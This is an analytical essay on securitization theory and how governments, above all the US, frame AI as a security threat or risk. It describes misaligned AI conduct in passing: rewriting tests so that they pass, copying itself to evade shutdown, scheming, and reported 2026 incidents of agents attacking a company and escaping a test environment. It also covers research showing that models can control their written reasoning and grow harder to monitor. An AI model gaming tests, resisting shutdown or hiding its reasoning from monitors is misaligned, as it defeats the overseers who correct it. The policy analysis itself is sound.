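# Securitization of AI and its effect on attention to misalignment

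## What does it mean to treat a problem as a security matter?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside the usual rules of politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or compulsory control of an industry. The term comes from international relations, where scholars have applied it mostly to migration, religion, the environment and health. Governments now describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, and people who fear that advanced AI systems could escape human control disagree about whether this helps. Treating AI as a security matter might bring money, expertise and caution to the problem of control, or it might make that problem secondary to beating rival states. The outcome depends largely on how security treatment changes an issue and on whose survival the government is trying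 to protect.

### From a speech to an emergency

The theory grew out of a dispute at the end of the Cold War. Some scholars wanted security studies to stay with military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, argued that the second group had taken over two bad assumptions from the first: that security exists "out there" before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. He asked instead what people do when they call something a security problem. His answer drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had observed that some sentences perform an action rather than describe one, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". On Wæver's account, a state representative who says "security" moves an issue into a special category and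 claims a right to use any means necessary against it.

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde built this idea into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the central text of what scholars call the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) and Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, describe the steps of securitization in much the same way. First, a speaker with some authority, usually a political leader but sometimes an agency, a lobby or a pressure group, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival. This valuable thing, called the referent object, may be a state, a national identity, an economy or an ecosystem. The speaker then calls for measures that ordinary procedure would not allow. Finally, an audience, meaning the people whose acceptance the speaker needs, agrees or refuses.

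A claim that an issue is a security threat is only a securitizing move until the audience accepts it. If the audience refuses, the issue stays in normal politics, where people handle it through open debate, ordinary law and trade-offs against other goals. Wæver compared the move to raising a bet, because a government that warns of danger and fails to persuade its audience puts its own standing in doubt.

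Critical Legal Thinking illustrates the difference with road accidents and terrorism. Road accidents kill many more people each year, but governments deal with them through speed limits, vehicle standards and road budgets, and the public tolerates some deaths as part of driving. Since 2001, terrorism has led to mass surveillance, suspended civil rights and wars. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras traces how this happened at the United Nations, in a journal symposium that opens with Rita Floyd's *Symposium introduction*. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, the Security Council adopted a resolution, initiated by the United States, that required every member state to change its criminal law to disrupt terrorist financing. De Londras treats the resolution as the securitizing move and the member states as the audience. Nearly all of them reported on their progress within a few months,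 but their acceptance was partly coerced because the resolution was binding.

The number of dead cannot explain why governments treat bombings and car crashes so differently. Part of the explanation may be Buzan's remark, taken up by Wæver, that military threats have traditionally come first because they arrive fast and provoke outrage at unfair play. Bombings may provoke more of this outrage because someone meant to kill, whereas most car crashes are accidents.

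### Success is not proof of danger

A securitizing move can succeed whether or not the danger is real. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, recall that George W. Bush convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held a ready stock of weapons of mass destruction. The securitization succeeded even though no such stock existed. Conversely, no government has securitized road deaths, though they are a real and large harm. The Copenhagen School mostly studies how people come to agree that something is a threat, rather than whether it is one. Its theory is therefore useful for describing what officials do with AI, but of little use for deciding whether they are right to worry.

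Buzan and his co-authors required only that a security claim gain enough "resonance" with its audience to make emergency measures defensible, and critics have long complained that nobody can tell when this has happened. Some researchers take a change of policy as the sign, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences that disagree. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, in which Tony Blair failed to win over the public but obtained the agreement of Parliament, which was enough. They suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one that gives the speaker the power to act. This approach is sensible for AI. A minister's speech about threats to survival is a securitizing move, but it takes a budget, a law or an order to show that somebody with power accepted it.

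### Why Wæver preferred less security

Wæver himself preferred desecuritization, which means moving an issue from security handling back into normal politics. He summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" His main reason was that those who run the state decide what counts as a security problem, so they can use the label to take control of an issue and shut out opponents. His leading example was Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where communist governments could treat almost any unwanted social change as a threat to the survival of the state. Western politicians who pursued détente, the relaxation of East-West tension, tried to make such claims harder to sustain by stabilising relations with these governments, which would remove their excuses for repression.

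Wæver also argues that security and insecurity, usually thought of as opposites, both involve a security problem, and differ in whether there is a response to it. In both cases, people still see the issue as a matter of threat and defence. Desecuritization takes the issue out of that frame, so that people can deal with it as economics, law or ordinary policy.

Wæver granted that calling pollution and other environmental damage a security problem attracts attention, and Buzan had written of the label's "enormous power" to mobilise people. But Wæver also gathered several objections from other writers. Environmental harm is generally unintended, whereas security has traditionally meant a contest in which one side tries to impose its will on another. Treating the harm as a security problem also puts centralised state bodies in charge, and they may not be good at solving it. It also encourages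 people to look for danger beyond the border and overlook what they contribute themselves. This last objection applies easily to AI, because a government that looks abroad for the danger may neglect the developers in its own country.

Later research on disease gives some support to both halves of this assessment. Baele and Thomson report Stefan Elbe's finding that framing HIV/AIDS as a security issue can raise awareness and release resources. Elbe also found that it favours national responses over international cooperation, and shifts the work from civil society towards military and intelligence organisations that can override patients' civil liberties. Wæver preferred desecuritization but never ruled out securitization. He ended the 1995 chapter by acknowledging that securitization may at times seem necessary, and in a 2000 paper with Carsten Bagge Laustsen he called desecuritization the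 ideal only when other things are equal.

### Security by routine

Many later scholars found the focus on speeches too narrow. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald objected that the theory covers only what dominant actors say, and only at the moment they say it. Another group, which some call the Paris School, studied the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts instead of speeches.

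On this view, an issue can become a security matter without any leader declaring an emergency. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka give the example of European Union databases. As officials linked the systems for internal and external security, more kinds of staff began to work and think as security professionals. These professionals handled migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together and came to treat them as one connected problem, giving less weight to other ways of seeing them. Basaran, who takes a similar approach, studied the airport waiting zones where states hold travellers. Quite ordinary laws often create these zones, even though they look exceptional.

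If that is right, extraordinary measures are an unreliable test of whether securitization has occurred. De Londras reaches a similar conclusion about counterterrorism, where the laws and offices created after 2001 were permanent by design and have kept growing. But if routine paperwork can count as securitization, as the practice-based view allows, it becomes hard to distinguish security from ordinary administration. For AI, it seems best to watch both the declarations and the less visible matter of which agencies and professions end up doing the work.

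### Floyd's case for justified securitization

Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, accepts most of the Copenhagen School's analysis but rejects its ethics. In *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, Floyd (2019) objects that a general preference for desecuritization is "impractical in the face of real threats". She instead draws on just war theory, the tradition of argument about when war is permissible, to set conditions for starting, conducting and ending a securitization.

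Securitization may begin only if there is an objective and sufficiently probable threat to survival. The thing being protected, called the referent object, must deserve protection. A state or other social order deserves it if it meets people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders. Whoever securitizes must sincerely intend to protect the referent object and expect to do more good than harm, and securitization must be more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives. The measures taken must address only that threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. They must end when the threat has gone, ideally with a public announcement.

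In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd applies these conditions to the British lockdown of March and April 2020. Covid-19 threatened people's lives, as deaths in England ran at more than double the usual level. She doubts that it threatened the National Health Service itself, since overfull hospitals endanger patients but don't destroy the institution. The government had little to gain for itself, and a lockdown arguably promised to save more lives than voluntary shielding. She concludes that the lockdown was permissible but not obligatory, because the government could have tried milder policies first. It became harder to justify as economic damage and delayed cancer treatment mounted. Floyd holds that a permissible securitization can become obligatory where ordinary politics has already failed. In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, Floyd (2024) argues that states can have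 an overriding duty to protect people in their territory by securitizing.

The criminologist Ian Loader, writing in the same symposium as de Londras, doubts that anyone will apply such tests when it matters. The tests require officials to gather evidence and compare possible futures, but people make securitizing moves by claiming there is no time for that. He also quotes Floyd's admission that perhaps no actual securitization has ever passed them. For AI, the hardest condition to meet is likely to be that the threat is real and probable. People who disagree about how likely AI systems are to escape control will also disagree about whether emergency measures are just, and Floyd's framework cannot settle that disagreement. Under the framework, though, proof of one threat does not justify measures against another.

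### Three threats under one name

That connection matters because "AI" can name several dangers. Three terms help to keep them apart.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask a system to repair software so that it passes its tests, and the system rewrites the tests instead. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This could happen if a system copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its operators ordered a shutdown. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. In these cases the system does what its user wants, as when a fraudster has it write thousands of messages that pretend to come from the victims' banks.

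Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, because the programmer may notice the altered tests and restore them. The serious worry is a capable, misaligned system that nobody can stop.

A speaker who calls AI a security matter may see the threat as a rival state with better AI, people who misuse AI, or the AI system itself. The usual measures depend on which threat the speaker means. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examined twenty-five American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and found that some pointed to adversaries while others described a danger to all humanity.

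| Threat | Source of the harm | Usual referent object | Measures that suggest themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state with better AI | A foreign government | The nation | Faster development at home, secrecy, export limits |
| People who misuse AI | Criminals, terrorists, hostile agencies | The public and its infrastructure | Limits on access, monitoring of users, policing |
| The AI system itself | A misaligned system that people cannot stop | Humanity, including the rival's population | Testing, slower development, shared safety research, agreements with rivals |

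In a 2019 article, Floyd distinguishes threats that someone intends, such as those from a hostile state or a fraudster, from threats that someone causes unintentionally and threats with no human source, such as an asteroid. The developers of a misaligned system belong in the second category, since they may cause harm without intending it, either because they do not realise the danger or because they neglect one they could foresee. In this respect misalignment resembles pollution more than invasion, and Wæver's doubts about environmental security apply to it. Unlike pollution, however, a capable AI system might work around the people trying to fix the problem. Some scholars prefer to speak of a risk that needs lasting precaution rather than a threat to defeat, an approach called riskification. Others start from the referent object and speak of macrosecuritization when it is larger than a state,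 as humanity is.

The measures in the table can also work against each other. A government that fears falling behind a rival has reason to hurry and keep its research secret. If it fears the AI system itself, it has reason to wait for test results and share them, even with the rival. So whether securitization helps with misalignment depends on which of these dangers the speaker names and the audience accepts.

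## Who has framed AI as a security matter, and what did they name as the threat?

In the United States, official advisers on national security have mostly named China as the threat to the country. Scientists and some company heads have instead named AI itself as the threat, and humanity as what it endangers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI fell between these positions. Since 2025, President Trump has adopted the advisers' position and openly rejected the view that AI itself threatens humanity.

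### Commissions that named China

The earliest of the main securitizing moves came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president. It issued an interim report in 2019 and a final one in March 2021. To counter China, the commissioners wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, and the rest of the government to spend $32 billion by 2026 (Marine Corps Times, 2021). The government had by then adopted some of the commission's earlier recommendations in whole or in part, so part of the audience had already agreed.

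In November 2024 another advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first, The Washington Times (2024) reported, was a new "Manhattan Project", named after the secret wartime programme that built the first nuclear bomb. It would aim at "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk quotes the commissioners' definition of AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

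The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. This is close to what securitization theory calls an extraordinary measure. The commissioners warned Congress about falling behind China, rather than about who could control a machine that outdoes people at every task.

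Congress was a receptive audience for the threat, though not necessarily for the measure. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. At the time, neither Congress nor the administration intended to regulate the industry much.

### Scientists who named AI itself

The best-known move on behalf of humanity is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading AI scientists and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so a reader could think of a misaligned system that nobody can stop, or of terrorists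 who use AI to design a plague. It also proposes no measures. This vagueness probably made it easier to sign, but it gave governments little to accept or refuse.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced fuller statements in Oxford in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024 and Venice in September 2024. The Beijing participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They attributed these risks to unsafe development, deployment and use of AI, which covers both misalignment and misuse. They called for technical research and international governance in response. The statements present other states, including China, as partners in dealing with the danger.

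Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 doesn't fit neatly into either group. It listed AI's risks to biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among "national security dangers", so the nation was still the referent object, but the order was not mainly about an enemy. It also included loss of control, though only as one item among several, by defining the most powerful models to cover systems that might evade human control through deception.

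Biden's order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this as normal politics, because regulators of medicines and aircraft make similar demands. But the order's legal basis was a security law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which was written to direct industry towards national defence.

### Twenty-five texts compared

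Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined such differences by coding texts, which means labelling passages and counting the labels. They searched the websites of executive departments, such as State and Homeland Security, for documents that explicitly dealt with AI and national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They kept texts that took a nuanced or contrary view, to avoid selecting only those that fit a hypothesis. They added statements by scientific organisations and influential experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*, for a total of twenty-five texts.

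They drew their thirty codes first from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading. "Risk" occurred 1,135 times, "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. The table gives counts for the other leading codes and how often each occurred with four words for danger.

| Code | Total | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" | With "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
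| Security | 1,367 | 145 | 90 | 25 | 29 |
| Control | 659 | 106 | 14 | 13 | 41 |
| Militarization | 575 | 27 | 11 | 18 | 0 |
| Regulation | 457 | 66 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Protection | 388 | 27 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Impact | 293 | 45 | 4 | 9 | 12 |

These texts rarely discuss catastrophe and military rivalry together. "Catastrophic" never occurs with "militarization", and "adversary" occurs only once with "regulation". People who feared a catastrophe and people who feared a rival seem to have had different problems and remedies in mind. "Catastrophic" occurs most often with "control", which might suggest a worry about losing control, but the "control" code may also include things like export controls, and the counts do not separate them.

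The sharpest contrast is between the National Security Commission's report, for which the study cites the 2019 interim version, and Biden's order. "Militarization" accounts for 10.67% of codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, and "regulation" for 3.34% and 20.32%. The commissioners referred to China 696 times. In the order, "risk" makes up 42.24% of codings.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute this mainly to each institution's job. Defence and security bodies exist to deal with enemies, so they describe AI in terms of threats. Executive departments manage programmes and write rules, so they describe it in terms of risks. This difference matters for how governments handle loss of control. Scientists and technical organisations mostly present humanity as being in danger. Exceptions include the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee,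 wrote of a free world under threat from China. Two of the twenty-five texts, including a 2024 State Department statement on AI and sustainable development, did not treat AI as a security matter.

The institutional explanation is plausible, but comparing the report with the order cannot establish it, because the order came four years later, under another president, and after ChatGPT had made AI a public concern. The study raises the possibility that the president's politics matter, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but it calls the evidence inconclusive. Two events during Biden's presidency favour the institutional explanation. The National Security Commission published its final report, with its demand for money to counter China, about six weeks after he took office, and the US-China Commission called for its Manhattan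 Project.

Subject matter also explains part of the pattern. The study found a much higher share of "militarization", 43.7%, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which is a research office and not a defence body. But the report was titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a subject that is hard to cover without discussing the armed forces.

The corpus is also small, and the researchers chose it by hand. A long commission report counts for far more in the totals than the one-sentence extinction statement. The researchers classed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice as the discourse of American organisations, although Chinese scientists helped write them. Two outlets cannot represent the American press, and larger samples are possible. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes how Fast and Horvitz analysed thirty years of AI coverage in *The New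 York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for healthcare. They published their analysis years before the extinction statement, so this concern did not begin with the scientists' campaign of 2023.

More fundamentally, word counts cannot show whether an audience accepted any of these moves. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) instead treats visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a sign of successful securitization. Such limits are better evidence than counts of references to China, although a government might restrict visas for other reasons.

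### Official language in 2025 and 2026

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, official texts presented American leadership in AI as what needed protecting. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes his first AI order as a way to "enhance America's global AI dominance". It also lists the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. In December Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which opens with the claim that leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains".

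Companies used similar language when the government asked for advice on the Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites submissions from Amazon, Anthropic and others to show how thoroughly the industry had adopted the national security framing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the extinction statement two years earlier. A person can sincerely believe in both dangers, and a company that wants a government preoccupied with China to listen has reason to stress the danger that the government already accepts. The paper criticizes this framing because once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they treat choices about regulation as questions of national survival, and hardly anyone can then argue for rules.

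The fullest official statement of the threat is Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The dangers it lists are "external threats" to computer systems, theft of American technology by "adversaries", and criminals who use AI to break into computers. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are powerful enough for special handling, based on classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems.

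The order does not address AI systems that escape their developers' control. It mentions AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, only where someone uses them to obtain data unlawfully. Biden's order had at least included evasion of human control in a definition.

That omission became harder to overlook in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September Amodei published an essay that called for slower development. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Amodei and Altman, who were among the people best placed to know the technology, were making a securitizing move with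 the AI system as the threat.

Trump rejected it within days. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He claimed that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He also doubted that the leaders of any industry would sincerely ask for regulation that might bankrupt them.

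Trump used the national framing to dismiss the warning about AI itself, citing China as a reason. The Truthdig opinion piece *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that if American primacy is a national security imperative, the administration can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. Trump's posts do not represent the view of the whole government, but on this question Amodei and Altman most needed his agreement.

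Trump soon made a limited concession to public fears by signing a voluntary accord with the heads of several leading AI companies on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, independent external auditors and board committees to review the auditors' findings. The text allowed for these steps to become law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Safety checks by company boards and auditors belong to normal politics, especially when they are voluntary.

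On the same day, Trump ordered that "Super Intelligence" replace "Artificial Intelligence" as the official term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Five days later he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal effort. Its task, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of all Americans. The administration was now using a term long favored by people who feared machines that nobody could control to describe a technology in which it wanted America to lead.

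### Newer studies and Europe

Newer research partly confirms the pattern that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found, but suggests that security is only one of several ways people discuss AI. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, a study of 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025, also draws on securitization theory. One of the three patterns it identifies presents AI as an opportunity for human development and economic growth.

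For Europe the most useful comparison is by Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They took official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms tend to occur within fifteen words of each other. In the European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" is "health". The most influential terms concern certification, such as "conformity assessment" and "notified body", an organisation that checks products before they go on sale. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product that needs approval. In the American texts "risk" is the best-connected term, and the most influential ones are fields of use such as education, employment and finance. (In China's, "stability" is closest to the word for safety and security.)

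The American result is consistent with the earlier finding about Biden's order, which is among the texts that Guo and Zhang used. But they attribute to the United States as a whole a style that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found mainly in its executive departments. They also report that Americans treat safety as "robustness" and "reliability", but each word seems to occur only once in the American texts. Guo and Zhang count overlapping windows of fifteen words, so a single occurrence falls within fifteen windows, which is the number they report for each word. The European link between safety and health has more support, because "health" occurs at least 65 times by the same calculation. However, the EU's AI Act often lists health, safety and fundamental rights together, and this drafting habit may explain much of the link.

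Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI, but their own evidence makes this doubtful for Europe. The European procedures they describe resemble those for medical devices and machinery, and involve no enemy or emergency powers. The Copenhagen School would call this normal politics. Such rules could still help with misalignment if the tests covered it. But none of the twenty terms closest to "safety" in the European texts, or of the twenty closest in the American ones, refers to human control of AI systems.

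## Is loss of control better framed as a threat or as a risk?

Officials who fear losing control of an AI system can present the system as a threat, an enemy to stop, or they can present loss of control as a risk, an accident that hurried development and weak oversight make possible. Most practical work on loss of control deals with those conditions. The risk framing generally suits the problem, because developers create many of the conditions and can change them before anything goes wrong. It is weakest when the danger comes suddenly or nobody can measure it, and a government that wanted to halt the whole industry would probably have to present AI as a threat.

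### Corry's distinction

The international relations scholar Olaf Corry coined the term "riskification" for framing an issue as conditions that call for lasting precaution. Other writers had suggested that risk was becoming the new security, with governments making exceptional measures permanent and using them against dangers that were hypothetical or too small to threaten anyone's survival. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) argued that the Copenhagen School had largely ignored this change, but that stretching "securitization" to cover it would be a mistake, because calling something a risk makes a different kind of claim from calling it a threat.

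Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible. For a village beside a forest, an arsonist is a threat, and the villagers can try to catch him. Dry undergrowth is a risk because it could let a spark destroy the village. The villagers can't get rid of it permanently, so they clear it every year and keep a strip of bare ground between the trees and the houses. Corry calls managing such conditions "second-order" security politics and associates it with long-term precaution.

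*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) used the distinction to study how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted that paper's framework for AI. The table restates their version, in which "grammar" means how a speaker constructs the issue.

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
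|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will directly harm a valued object and may end its existence | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure the issue, adapt to it and change it |
| Political imperative | Defend the object against an outside threat | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Gain the most benefit by trading the issue off against other goods |
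| Effect | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Justifies precaution, including safety margins | Justifies compromise with other goals |

A safety margin is protection beyond what people expect to need, like the villagers' strip of bare ground. In normal politics, the villagers might build on the strip if housing were scarce enough, but under risk framing they would keep it bare even if most years passed without a fire.

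Scholars disagree about whether risk politics is separate from securitization. Corry holds that it is, and that keeping the two apart keeps securitization theory precise. Rhinard and colleagues treat risk as one type of securitization, and found signs of it in policies that officials presented as "business as usual". In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) use a single scale that runs from normal policymaking through degrees of riskification to full emergency treatment. They add that the line between riskification and normal government seems to be blurring.

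The dispute matters in practice because, if risk is a form of securitization, a government that speaks only of risks may still be expanding the power of its security agencies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, for example, lists continuous testing of AI models alongside close work with cyber security and defence science agencies. It seems most useful to keep Corry's distinction but apply it to the measures governments take rather than the words they use. A test before release adds a precaution within ordinary rules, even if a security agency helps to run it, whereas an emergency order suspends those rules. This does not fully answer the scholars who study daily practice, since a security agency may bring its habits of secrecy to the testing.

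### An adversary that its owners build

Some forms of loss of control resemble a contest with an enemy. A scheming system, which hides its real aims from its developers so that it can pursue them later, could adapt to people's defences. Events in 2026 made the comparison more natural. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) write that AI "turned guilty" that summer, and describe the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a conspiracy that lasted several days. They also recount how Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's testing environment and hacked several firms.

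However, framing loss of control as a threat assumes a danger from outside, such as a foreign army, which exists no matter how careful the defenders are. A misaligned AI system with internet access exists only because a developer trained it, gave it tools, and either gave it that access or failed to prevent it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate these conditions from the event that sets off a disaster. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control. The loss of control still requires a trigger, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They argue that completely solving misalignment would still leave some danger, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction.

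Researchers do not yet understand well how an AI system's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues focus on three things that people can set from outside: where the system works, what resources it can access and what it is allowed to do. Suppose a power company wants an AI agent to repair its software. The company would ask whether a failure could spread to other systems, whether the agent needs the internet for this job, and whether it may install a repair before an engineer approves it. It can answer these questions without knowing whether the agent is scheming.

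This is risk management, although Stix and colleagues write of loss of control "threats" and of national security throughout. Their definitions also show where the risk framing fits less well. They distinguish "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. A society can become resilient to deviations by learning from them, but it can't recover from extinction, so precautions against extinction have to work the first time. The word "threat", which implies that survival is at stake, is literally accurate for that outcome.

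### Tests, safety cases and halts

Most of the tools that governments and companies use against loss of control belong to risk management. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, in order to find dangerous conditions before anyone is harmed. Safety frameworks are documents in which companies specify which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards would then apply. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) draws on methods from other safety-critical industries. Its steps are to identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, and treat them, with a governance system overseeing the work.

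Incident reporting has a similar purpose, because an accident or near miss can reveal a weakness that other developers share. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report. Such a report can also prompt an emergency response, so incident reporting can fit both the threat and risk framings.

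A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the system is safe, rather than requiring critics to show that it is dangerous. This demanding form of precaution can block a model's public release even when no one has declared an emergency. An aviation authority does something similar when it refuses to certify an aircraft.

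A compulsory halt across the whole industry is harder to justify in terms of risk. It would stop developers that had broken no rule and whose models had passed every test. The government would have to override contracts and property rights on a large scale, probably at short notice, and persuade the public and the courts that waiting for more evidence was too dangerous. To do that, it would have to present loss of control as an urgent threat to survival. Legislators could reduce the need for this argument by passing a law in advance that lets a regulator order a halt when tests show a specified danger. They would still have to agree on the danger and the test, and they would probably need to use some threat framing to get the law passed.

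### One finding in three grammars

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models, published a finding about monitorability that could support very different policies. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a task.

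Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used AISI's pre-release model tests to track the properties that make such monitoring possible. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this is a concern because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, so they rely more on catching the systems that do not.

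OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points the same way. It measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning, and training on text produced by other models, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

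An official who framed the problem as a threat would say that AI systems are becoming able to hide from the people who guard them. The policy that follows is an emergency order against training or using any model that monitors cannot read, enforced by a security agency. The agency might also classify the test results, in case future models learned from them how to avoid detection. But AISI found a decline in properties that people depend on to catch bad behaviour, which is different from finding that models have hostile aims. According to OpenAI's results, part of the problem also comes from how developers design and train their models. An order against developers might still be wise, but it would be based on evidence of a dangerous condition rather than of hostile aims.

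Framed as a risk, declining monitorability is a condition that would let a misaligned system do harm unnoticed. A regulator would have developers measure the monitorability of every new model and keep it well above the level at which monitors start to fail. Agents would get less access to sensitive systems as monitoring got worse, and developers would prepare other methods of oversight before they needed them.

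AISI gives similar advice. Its May 2026 paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. It concluded that existing techniques largely worked for the systems of the time, but depended on conditions that were likely to erode. It suggested that developers preserve the oversight they have, measure how exposed they are to losing it, and invest in newer techniques as a fallback.

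Safety cases could give such advice some force. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. If monitorability declined and the company found no other evidence of safety, its argument that the model is safe would fail. A rule requiring a sound safety case would then bar the company from using the model, even if nobody had caught the model doing anything wrong.

In normal politics, legislators would treat readable reasoning as one useful feature among others. If models that reason internally turned out to be cheaper or more capable, legislators might accept them for translation but require readable reasoning in banking. They might also leave the choice to developers and make them pay for any damage. O'Keefe and Winter reject this kind of compromise and take a position closer to precaution. They argue that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that reduce people's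 ability to scrutinise it, because systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

The risk policy follows more directly from AISI's findings than the other two do. It also assumes that monitorability will decline slowly enough for developers to respond. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether developers will move to models that reason entirely in their internal state. If developers did, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear, and precautions that depended on it might fail together.

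### Precaution can be slow and hard to end

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour risk management for AI because they expect it to produce more lasting and cooperative responses than identifying threats would. But their evidence is the wording of texts by officials, scientists and journalists, which cannot show how the policies turned out. Some evidence about results comes from climate adaptation, meaning preparation for floods, storms and other effects of a changing climate, and it is less encouraging for risk management.

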